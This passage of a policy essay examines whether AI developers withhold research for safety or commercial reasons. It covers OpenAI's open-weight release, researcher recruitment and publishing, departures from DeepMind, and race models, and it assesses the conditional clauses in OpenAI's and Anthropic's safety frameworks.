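The length of the embargo is also some evidence of its purpose. A six-month delay is useful in a commercial race, because by then the company has used the idea and moved on to others. But a method that helps people do harm will usually be about as harmful six months later. (Security flaws are an exception, since a delay gives the maker time to fix them.) A laboratory worried mainly about danger would be more likely to withhold a paper indefinitely, or until some defence existed.

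Most of this comes from anonymous staff cited in a newspaper, but Hassabis has since said much the same on the record. He told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that "there's so much commercial pressure" that some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable. The commercial explanation is more believable because he gave it when he could have repeated his 2016 warning to Musk about the dangers of open-sourcing AI.

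By August 2026 DeepMind had organised itself more tightly around improving and selling Gemini, and some of its researchers thought this was displacing open-ended science, according to interviews in Fortune (2026).

### OpenAI's return to open weights

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone could download them, modify them and use them commercially. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that the larger model performs close to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller paid models, on reasoning tests. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5 but kept its weights private.

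Part of the reason was demand from start-ups and developers. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had explained in a statement reprinted by Willison (2025) that they wanted to customise models for specialised tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data. OpenAI could not easily meet those needs with a model that ran only on its own servers. Competition mattered too. After the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek's free models, Altman had said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history".

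OpenAI gave up little with the release. It kept back the training data and methods behind its most advanced models, which Fortune (2025) called its "crown jewels". It told developers that its paid service remained the best option for anyone who needed images or built-in tools, and it made the free models compatible with that service. OpenAI had become a little like Bostrom's mining company, because its free models could bring customers to the paid ones.

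OpenAI also tested what an attacker could do with the model once its weights were public, since anyone who has the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. It retrained the model itself on specialised biology and cybersecurity data and measured what the resulting versions could do. They did not reach the "high" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. Three groups of outside experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their suggestions. It said the results informed its decision to release the model.

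Because gpt-oss passed a safety test and releasing it also made commercial sense, its release does not show whether OpenAI based the decision on the test result or on commercial interest. A more revealing case would be a model that passed the same test while it was still the best OpenAI had, or one that failed the test after it had lost its commercial value.

OpenAI listed four releases between 29 September and 4 November 2026: an image generator, two versions of GPT-6.1 and the worldwide launch of GPT-6 in ChatGPT. It presented all four as products and none as an open-weight release.

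According to AI Frontiers, an unspoken consensus was forming between OpenAI and Meta in 2025: "open source behind the frontier, closed source at the cutting edge". The wider market showed a similar split a year later. In a ranking from 1 September 2026 reproduced in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla estimated that open models lagged closed ones by roughly four months.

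Releasing models once they fall behind the frontier is a different policy from promising to stop releasing them once they become dangerous. Because the frontier keeps moving, a company that always published the weights of its year-old models would eventually publish models of any given capability, however dangerous, once it had something better to sell. A promise to stop at a dangerous level requires a fixed capability threshold. The test OpenAI applied to gpt-oss has one on paper, but no open-weight release has yet forced the company to choose between that threshold and its commercial interest.

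### When profit and safety both favour secrecy

A company that withholds its best methods may be keeping a promise to the public to restrict dangerous work, or a promise to its investors to protect their money. Someone who sees only that the company has stopped publishing cannot tell which promise it is keeping.

If a safety-minded developer withholds work only when it is dangerous, and a profit-minded one only when secrecy is profitable, they behave differently in just two of the four possible situations, when the work is dangerous but secrecy is unprofitable and when the work is safe but secrecy is profitable.

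| | Secrecy pays | Secrecy does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Publication is dangerous** | Both withhold | Only the safety-minded developer withholds |
| **Publication is safe** | Only the profit-minded developer withholds | Both publish |

If OpenAI's tests were right, gpt-oss belongs in the bottom right corner, where both developers publish. GPT-4's methods belong in the left-hand column. Withholding them suggests a profit motive only if they were safe to publish, and outsiders couldn't tell whether they were. Sutskever's remarks are therefore better evidence of OpenAI's motives than the decision to withhold.

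When a developer withholds dangerous work, how much an outsider learns about its motives depends on whether withholding was profitable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the outsider initially thinks the developer is equally likely to be safety-minded or profit-minded. If it withholds dangerous work that is also profitable to keep secret, the probability that it is safety-minded stays at 50 per cent, however often this happens, because both kinds of developer would do the same. But suppose it withholds dangerous work that it could have profited from publishing, and that a safety-minded developer would do this nine times in ten and a profit-minded one only once in ten. After one such decision, the outsider should be 90 per cent confident that the developer is safety-minded.

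Timing can also help an outsider separate the motives. A company that starts withholding research before anyone has identified a risk probably has a reason other than safety. GPT-4 is a partial example, since OpenAI cited safety but its chief scientist thought the safety reason lay mostly in the future. Timing is weaker evidence if the company can explain why it needed to withhold research early, as OpenAI perhaps could have.

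Withholding safety findings points more clearly to commercial motives, because work on a model's flaws often helps other developers and the public more than it helps anyone do harm. A company that cared mainly about danger would usually want to publish it. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays staff claims that DeepMind held back research showing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, as well as poor results for Google's own. There can be good reasons to delay a paper about a vulnerability, since attackers could use it, but according to ITdaily the concern was that DeepMind might look "hostile", which is a worry about relations between companies. In a related case, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that Meta published the weights of its most advanced models without any public assessment against its own safety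 framework, though the framework did not commit it to one.

Outsiders seldom learn about unpublished findings unless staff tell them, and staff may not feel free to. In November 2026, DeepMind employees complained about contracts that forbid them to disparage the company. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that many had signed the clause as a condition of employment and dozens had joined an internal discussion of it. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind*, Google said it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had changed its contracts for new employees, but researchers wanted it to change the old contracts too. A clause like this can discourage people from speaking even if no court would enforce it.

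A company might also go on publishing dangerous results that have no commercial value to it. Suppose a firm that sells office software discovered a cheap way to make a toxin. Publishing the method would lose it no customers, so it would have little commercial reason to keep the method secret. If it published the method but hid how it trains its models, it would be hard to believe that danger was its reason for secrecy. None of the decisions described above is a clear example of this, and a company would have to care little about both its reputation and other people to act this way.

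### Whether the motive matters

Many people would reply that it does not matter why a company keeps a dangerous method secret, since terrorists cannot download it either way. Commercial secrecy may even be the more dependable kind, because a company that would lose money by publishing has a reason to withhold the method even if it is neither virtuous nor closely watched. Hassabis, who regrets the decline in sharing, also told Albergotti that it "may be a good thing" if AI advances less quickly as a result.

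A company's motive for withholding doesn't matter when judging a single decision. If GPT-4's training methods were dangerous, OpenAI protected people by keeping them secret, even if it did so because of its rivalry with Google. The motive matters when people have to rely on the company's future decisions, because commercial secrecy covers what is valuable, which only partly overlaps with what is dangerous. Commercial secrecy can also end when the market changes. OpenAI kept the weights of its new language models private for years, then found customers who wanted to download them. At that point the safety test protected the public, but OpenAI could have satisfied those customers without running it.

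Secrecy for profit also hides information that would benefit the public. AI Frontiers argues that closed models leave users dependent on a few companies whose systems they cannot inspect, and that outsiders can search an open model for hidden faults before relying on it. This argument is weaker for models that are dangerous to release, but a profit-minded company has no reason to limit its secrecy to those models.

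Commercial secrecy may not keep methods from competing companies. Employees of leading AI laboratories have told Albergotti that secrecy hardly slows progress, because researchers change companies so quickly that the work might as well be public. Hassabis thinks it does slow progress, and nobody has measured the effect. If the employees are right, secrecy keeps methods from academics and the public, while competing companies get them by hiring each other's staff.

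## Recruiting and the culture of researchers

A laboratory that hires people by offering to let them publish has made a promise to its staff as well as to the public. If it later restricts publication, it takes away something that some of them joined for. Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, gave recruitment as a reason to stay open for the time being in his 2016 email. In the model used earlier, this help with hiring is part of B, the developer's private gain from publishing. B therefore depends partly on how much researchers care about publishing and what a developer can offer them instead.

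### Why researchers want to publish

Bostrom argues that AI researchers prefer to work where they can publish and speak at conferences, partly because other employers can see little of what they do inside a company apart from their papers. He thinks this motive is probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing what they can do. They are also the people a laboratory most wants to hire.

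Employers do respond to papers. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. ICLR makes its referees' reports public for rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so the economists could compare accepted authors with similar authors whose papers had earned similar ratings but not got in. An accepted paper raised the chance of moving to one of six big technology companies by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. (Among students it appeared only for men. Women whose papers got in became more likely to win a tenure-track university job instead.)

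The six companies include Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The study measures how papers affect careers, which researchers may not consider when choosing jobs. Its results are still consistent with Bostrom's guess about young researchers. A student who joins a laboratory that forbids publication stops producing the papers that employers look at.

Researchers also learn at university that they ought to share their results. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the "communist norm" of science. Under this norm, discoveries belong to the scientific community, and discoverers get recognition in return for sharing them. Researchers who believe this may object to secrecy even if they have nothing to gain personally from publishing.

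Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, drew on both motives in 2016 when he explained how he hired. According to Business Insider, he told an audience in London that publishing at his laboratory was "not just a possibility, it's a requirement", and that a scientist's career depends on intellectual impact. If a company tells scientists they can't talk about their work, he said, "you basically ruin their career". LeCun was advertising his own laboratory, but he was also describing what he thought would attract the researchers he wanted.

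### What permission to publish is worth

If scientists value publishing, they should accept lower pay for a job that allows it. Comparing different scientists could obscure this pattern, because the ablest may get both more money and more freedom. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) therefore studied postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers before accepting one, and compared the offers made to the same person to remove differences in ability. The more scientific jobs paid less, even among offers from employers other than universities. The result depended heavily on comparing offers within each person, as one would expect if differences in ability had obscured the pattern.

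Stern's result is an average from a market in which people had already sorted themselves into jobs. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, studied how much the value of publishing varies from person to person. They asked more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for work to choose among hypothetical jobs. The median candidate wanted 18 per cent more pay to take a job that ruled out publishing, but 24 per cent put no value on publishing, according to Harvard Business Review's *Scientists Require Higher Pay If They're Not Allowed to Publish* (2015). Over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would have given up publishing for no extra pay. Some candidates would not give it up at virtually any price.

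Sauermann and Roach found that the extra pay people wanted for giving up publishing was higher among those who wanted recognition from their peers or wanted to contribute to society, and lower among those who cared more about money. It was also higher among those who had trained at top institutions and thought themselves very able, and these researchers cost more to hire even when the job allowed publishing.

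None of this measures AI staff directly. Stern's subjects were biologists, and the PhD candidates were answering a questionnaire. Both studies also concern people choosing a job, whereas an AI developer that restricts publication changes the terms for people who already have one, along with colleagues they like and perhaps shares they can't yet sell. The survey also offered jobs with or without publishing, while a real laboratory may forbid papers about its main model but still allow papers about safety. The studies do show that the price scientists put on publishing varies a great deal from person to person, and this is probably true of AI researchers too.

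AI differs most in pay. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census records of their jobs and earnings. Adjusted for inflation, annual pay for the top 1 per cent in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while pay for the top 1 per cent in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. A researcher who moved from the first group to the second in 2021 would have taken a pay cut of about 80 per cent, which is far larger than a premium of 18 per cent.

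Researchers who moved into industry published much less. Three years after leaving a university, they were writing about 65 per cent fewer papers a year and obtaining 530 per cent more patents, relative to researchers who had moved between universities. Their pay rose by 63 per cent relative to the same group. Miserocchi and colleagues, using different data, found that researchers' output of papers had fallen by roughly 57 per cent five years after a move to one of the six big companies, relative to people who took tenure-track jobs.

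Secrecy doesn't quite explain the drop in publishing after researchers moved to industry. The moves that Akcigit and colleagues studied took place between 2004 and 2018, when companies such as Google and Facebook were publishing freely. Miserocchi and colleagues found that AI papers fell by about 46 per cent, while papers in the rest of computer science fell by about 65 per cent. A company trying to protect its AI methods would hold back the AI papers first. Many of these researchers had probably been given other work, and some had been publishing at an unusual rate before they moved, which exaggerates the drop. Either way, researchers were giving up a large part of their publishing for industry jobs well before the leading laboratories restricted publication. They kept the option to publish, and some of them may have valued it more than we would infer from their output.

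Access to computers was probably part of the exchange too. Universities can rarely afford the hardware that modern AI research needs. Before 2017, when Google researchers published the Transformer design, about 2.6 per cent of academic AI researchers under 40 left each year for large, long-established companies. The rate then rose to 3.8 per cent, while moves to other firms stayed flat. Akcigit and colleagues connect the change to the Transformer, which gives an advantage to organisations with the most data and computing power. Their figures cannot separate the effect of access to computers from that of the salaries the same companies could pay. An earlier survey, *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010), found that PhD students who preferred industry cared more about both salary and access to resources than those who preferred a university, and had a weaker "taste for science".

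### Who stays when a laboratory closes

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers whose feelings about publishing match those in the 2014 survey, and it bans publication. A rival offers each of them the same job at the same pay, with publishing allowed. About 24 have no reason to move. If the laboratory raises everybody's pay by 18 per cent, it keeps about half. It can't keep all of them, because a few would insist on publishing at any salary.

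If half the researchers leave over a publication ban, those who stay are likely to be the ones who mind it least. Their replacements knew about the ban when they applied, so they won't mind much either. A few years later, the laboratory can tighten the rules again and hear few complaints. In *The Price of Silence*, an earlier version of their study based on 1,400 life scientists, Sauermann and Roach tell managers that a firm may be able to keep its research secret without paying a large premium if it attracts scientists who care little about publishing.

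A laboratory that advertises its openness attracts researchers who care about openness. If it has promised to restrict publication later, each year of recruiting on those terms adds staff who will object when it does, which makes the promise harder to keep. This gives some support to Bostrom's worry that closing may be harder than opening.

Restricting publication causes problems with staff mostly during the transition, because secrecy is easy to maintain once the objectors have left. A developer that could get through one bad year of resignations would face little further resistance. But a developer that could not risk such a year, perhaps because it was in a close race, might put off the restrictions until the race was over. This delay is the main worry if the capabilities that trigger the promise are likely to arrive near the end of a race.

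A laboratory that restricts publication may also lose its best people. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach found that abler scientists cared more about publishing, and they warn that a firm staffed by people who don't mind secrecy may be less able. But in a study of PhDs who go to work for companies, Justine Boudou found a correlation of only 0.28 between their productivity in academic research and their productivity in industry. Those who did better in industry also needed less extra pay to go there. If that holds in AI, a laboratory that restricts publication could lose many of its best authors but fewer of its best engineers.

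All of this holds only if a rival offers the same job without a publication ban. If every leading laboratory restricts publication, an unhappy researcher can stay, move to another closed laboratory, or return to a university for much lower pay. Most will stay in industry. Employers might then judge researchers by their work on famous models, as they used to judge them by their papers, although nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

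### Apple opens up

Until 2016, Apple banned its AI researchers from publishing so that it could keep possible features of future products secret. According to Fortune (2016), the ban made people doubt whether the company was at the cutting edge and hurt its ability to attract top talent. In December 2016 its director of AI research, Russ Salakhutdinov, announced at the field's main conference that Apple would start publishing. SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016) reported that the aim was to attract and retain researchers. Apple published its first AI paper within weeks of the announcement.

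Apple is among the most secretive companies in the world and had plenty of money to offer researchers instead, so its reversal on publishing is good evidence that publication mattered to AI researchers at that time. Some of its competitors allowed publishing, and LeCun had said the month before that Apple's secrecy could hurt its hiring.

In 2025, the team that built Apple's AI models wanted to release several of them as open-source software. This would have shown the team's progress and brought in outside help, but it would also have shown how much worse the models became when Apple shrank them to fit on an iPhone. Craig Federighi, the head of software, refused, as Tilley and Ma reported in The Information. About a dozen of Apple's AI researchers and engineers left for rivals that year. One was Ruoming Pang, who had led the team and went to Meta in a deal reportedly worth more than $200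 million, according to iClarified's *Apple Hit by 'Talent War' as a Dozen AI Researchers Join Rivals* (2025).

The refusal may have annoyed Pang, but $200 million is enough to explain the move. In 2016 Apple could fix much of its recruiting problem by letting researchers publish papers. By 2025 it was competing with companies that would pay a single researcher more than many start-ups are worth.

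### Departures from DeepMind

Google DeepMind is the closest thing to a test of what happens when an open laboratory starts to restrict publication. It had promised recruits something like a university. Sid Jayakumar, who spent seven years there before founding a start-up, told Sifted that DeepMind had asked senior researchers "to replicate an academic setting within industry". He thinks DeepMind was right to move on from that model, but said that people who came for the academic setting could see that "what we were hired to do is no longer the priority".

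The complaints about DeepMind's stricter publication rules come from seven current and former scientists who spoke to the Financial Times, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Their accounts are enough to establish that the rules changed, but too few to show how many of their colleagues minded.

In August 2026, Fortune published data from Zeki, a firm that tracks technical talent, showing that DeepMind was adding about two researchers or advanced engineers for each one who left, down from roughly 12. Zeki's researchers noted that the decline coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules and suggested that the rules might have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions.

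The ratio of hires to departures can fall even when no more people leave. If a laboratory loses 50 people a year and cuts its hiring from 600 to 100, the ratio drops from 12 to 2. Researchers also had other reasons to leave. In a separate article, Fortune (2026) described delayed models and a public fight between Google and its staff over defence contracts. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late by August 2026, which some company sources blamed partly on low morale, and Hassabis was stepping aside.

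Over the previous 12 months, 25 per cent of DeepMind's leavers had gone to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the training methods of their best models secret, so a researcher who left DeepMind mainly because it wouldn't let them publish such methods would gain little by joining either. In 2025 Anthropic added 22 people for every one who left, against 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta, which had the strongest tradition of publishing of the three. Fast growth inflates Anthropic's figure, and a safety researcher can still publish a good deal there. Even so, these figures suggest that a laboratory doesn't have to publish its methods to hire.

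*Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI in June 2026, and that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, left for Anthropic the same week. People this famous don't need another paper to prove their skill. The burden of a publication ban would probably fall on their junior colleagues, whose resignations don't make the news.

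DeepMind probably lost some staff because of its publication rules, but nobody has shown how many, and the rules were probably not the main reason for its trouble. Publishing helped a lot with recruiting in 2016. By 2026, pay and the chance to work at a leading lab seem to have replaced most of that appeal, at least for established researchers. This makes a promise to restrict publication later easier to keep than it looked when Sutskever wrote his email.

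Researchers who leave for competitors also take a laboratory's methods with them, along with practical knowledge that never gets into papers. Three in five of the people who left DeepMind went to three competitors. If a laboratory restricts publication to protect its lead and drives out people who understand its methods, it could lose more of the lead than it saves.

DeepMind has tried to slow this down with noncompete clauses. Some of its staff have had to stay out of the industry for up to a year after leaving, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). A year is a long time in AI, so such a clause protects a commercial lead fairly well. It also makes it harder to resign in protest, which keeps some objectors at the company.

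### Staff who want more withheld

Researchers don't always push for openness. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that by November 2026 many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Researchers with direct knowledge of the issue feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

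The evidence comes from two dozen anonymous sources familiar with the debate, not from a survey of the two companies, which have thousands of staff. "Many" could mean a tenth of the researchers or most of them. But any researchers who own shares in their employer would expect to gain from a successful release, so they had some reason to keep quiet.

They were also talking about releasing products, which is a smaller step than publishing weights because the company can switch a product off. Someone who thinks a model is too dangerous to release as a product would presumably object even more strongly to publishing its weights. It is less clear what they would think of a paper on how the company trained it.

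OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security. The spokesperson also objected that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". This objection is fair, since several of the year's worst incidents involved unreleased models, but it also suits Anthropic's commercial interest in selling its models.

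The same person can resent a ban on publishing and want a dangerous model kept private. In the 2014 survey, scientists who wanted to contribute to society put a higher price on publishing, but that same motive gives them good reason to accept secrecy once they believe a result would hurt people. A researcher who publishes to advance their career loses the paper whatever the company's reason for blocking it. A developer that restricts publication because of danger might therefore meet less resistance than one that does so because of competition, provided that its staff believe the stated reason, which they may not after years of commercial secrecy.

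*'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, spent months urging stronger limits on a deal with the Pentagon and resigned after Google signed it. About 600 Google employees had reportedly opposed the agreement. The dispute was about military use of AI, not publication, but it shows that selection can also remove staff who favor restraint. When a company overrules the people who worry most about danger, some of them leave, and the next proposal meets less opposition. A developer could therefore lose both the researchers who would have resisted restricting publication and those who would have insisted on it.

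Researchers who resign can still help outsiders by saying what they saw. But some DeepMind contracts restrict criticism for life, according to Radar Digital, and a researcher considering resigning over a dangerous release might not want to rely on Google's assurance that it leaves former employees alone.

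## What rivals publish

A developer whose staff would accept secrecy may still see little point in withholding a method that a rival is about to publish. Any harm from the method would still happen, only a little later, and the rival would get the credit. If its rivals keep their methods secret, a developer that publishes gives away part of its lead and gets nothing in return. Whether a company keeps a promise to restrict publication therefore depends partly on what other companies do.

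A short delay can still be useful. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months, so a leading developer probably gains roughly that much time by keeping its weights private. That is enough time to fix a lot of vulnerable software, but probably not enough to prepare for a new biological weapon.

### Two firms with the same secret

Suppose two leading firms have each found the same dangerous method and nobody else has. As in the earlier model, a firm that publishes alone gains 6, its lead is worth 8, and the harm it counts against itself is 1. If both publish, each gains 3. If either firm publishes, both count the harm, and both lose their lead because it is a lead over the rest of the field. In each cell, Firm A's payoff comes first.

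| | Firm B withholds | Firm B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A withholds** | 0, 0 | −9, −3 |
| **Firm A publishes** | −3, −9 | −6, −6 |

If B withholds, A does better by withholding too (0 against −3). If B publishes, A loses its lead anyway and does better by publishing too, because it gets a share of the credit (−6 against −9). The same is true for B. Both firms would rather keep the secret, but if each expects the other to publish, both will.

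In the earlier model, a lead worth 8 made a promise to close credible without any penalty, but it is no longer enough when a rival might publish. Firm A loses 3 by publishing if B withholds and gains 3 if B publishes, so A should withhold only if it thinks B is more likely than not to withhold too. The more rivals there are, the less likely it is that all of them will withhold. If seven other firms had the method and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of keeping it secret, the chance that all seven would do so is about 48 per cent.

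If the lead is worth only 2, each firm gains 3 by publishing, whether or not the other does. Both therefore publish and end up with 0, the same as if neither had published, and the public suffers the harm without either firm gaining. Both firms would need to face a penalty for publishing, because trusting each other isn't enough in this case.

The table exaggerates by treating a second publication as a pure duplicate, which it rarely is. The first firm might publish a vague paper and the second might add working code. Outsiders may also need months to rebuild what a developer withholds, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. The excuse that somebody else will publish is therefore stronger when somebody else has already published the same details.

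### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models how competition affects precautions in building AI. The model doesn't include a decision about whether to publish, but it underlies Bostrom's worry that openness about capabilities could make a race more dangerous.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't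 care whose AI works, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in one race out of n, where n is the number of teams, and in those races it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance when

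s = μ/(en)

Safety is complete if μ is at least en. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A high μ increases it, because a team then gains little advantage by reducing its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When e is 1 and μ is 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
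|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% |
| Its own capability | 50% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 75% |

Information about capabilities makes things worse because a team that knows it is weak will take risks to catch up. When every team's capability is public, the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is the capability gap between it and the second team. This is the level that just deters the second team from trying to overtake it.

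There are exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

The leader's rule, Δ/e, gives some idea of how publishing methods would affect safety. If e is 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If it publishes methods that halve its lead, its safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent. But Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, e. If publishing halved both e and Δ, the leader's safety level would not change. The model doesn't establish which effect is larger.

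The numbers depend on some strong assumptions. One is that there is a single race with one winner, whereas real developers have been overtaking each other every few months. Another is that a disaster is equally bad for every team, whoever causes it. A third is that no team can make a binding promise, although the paper suggests agreements as a solution.

For a promise about publication, the assumption that matters most is that safety slows a team down. Pausing for testing does, but withholding a paper slows a team only a little, and it also slows the teams that would have read it. A race therefore makes a promise to pause harder to keep, but it may well make it easier for the leader to keep a promise to withhold its methods.

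### A model of release dates

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, studies two firms that choose when to release a model. Waiting makes the model better and less harmful, but the first firm to release gets the larger share of the market. In the main example, where that share is 70 per cent, Qi concludes that both firms release at time 0.38, although 2.64 would be best for society. Promises to wait make no difference if nothing enforces them. If others can see and punish a broken promise, the firms can wait until 2.40.

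The paper, which Qi labels "preliminary and incomplete", has a serious mistake that undercuts its apparent support for commitment devices. If both firms release at 0.38, each gets half the market for a poor product, a payoff of about 0.15 in the paper's own model. A firm that let its rival go first and waited until 2.40 would get 30 per cent of the market for a much better product, a payoff of about 0.21. It would therefore wait, and the two firms would not release together. In the usual solution to a game like this, one firm releases very early and the other much later. The corrected model still has one rushed release, but the releases no longer cluster, although Qi treats four frontier releases in November 2025 as a striking confirmation that they do.

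The result about promises is closer to an assumption than a finding. In the proof, a firm that has made a credible commitment cannot release early, so it follows that a binding promise would help. Schelling had already made this point with his example of a house buyer who binds himself to a maximum price. But the model gives no reason to think that an AI company's promise would bind it.

### What OpenAI may do if a rival is careless

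OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets levels of capability above which the company must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a system above one of these levels without comparable safeguards.

It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to this clause.

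This clause lets a company weaken its safeguards until they are only slightly better than those of its least careful rival. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 10 and two careful companies, both with this clause, scored 9. If a third company released a dangerous model with safeguards that scored 2, the first two could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the third. The condition about overall risk might stop them earlier, but each could argue that the careless company had already caused most of the harm.

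OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. An internal safety group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a designee decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The framework states that the safety group cannot "filibuster".

When OpenAI's safety group judges whether a new model's safeguards are good enough, one factor it must consider is the risk that other companies' models already pose. A careless rival could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards even if OpenAI never invokes the clause or makes the public acknowledgement it requires.

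### How Anthropic's promise became conditional

In the 2023 version of its policy, which contained the promise to pause, Anthropic discussed rivals in a footnote about how it would define its safety levels. It wrote that if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Its stated purpose was to avoid a race to the bottom.

By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a different footnote, in which the company wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. The company reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered the safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own systems, and push the US government to regulate.

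Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes rivals a central concern, where earlier versions discussed them in footnotes. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It hopes to advance the industry-wide measures, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In place of the old promise, it publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals and not hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts review the reports in some circumstances.

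Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests had left it unsure whether models had crossed the thresholds, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly. And some of the protections it would eventually need, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve. A RAND report had called that level of security "currently not possible".

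An appendix sets out what the company still promises in relation to competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it does |
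| A competitor has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains no promise to delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, or where nobody can tell whether any are. This is also the case people worry about most. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" even where none of the situations covered in the appendix applied, which leaves the decision to the company. Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications, and the July version keeps that wording.

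### An honest condition or an exit

The two-firm table offers a defense of these clauses. A firm that wants to withhold only if its rival does would be lying, or fooling itself, if it promised to withhold regardless. A conditional promise matches what the firm will want to do, so others have more reason to believe it. It may also influence rivals, who learn that the firm will withhold if they do. On this reading, Anthropic's second situation is an offer to cooperate.

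The less charitable reading is that the condition will almost never hold, so the promise requires almost nothing of the developer. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists commitments that Anthropic abandoned, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

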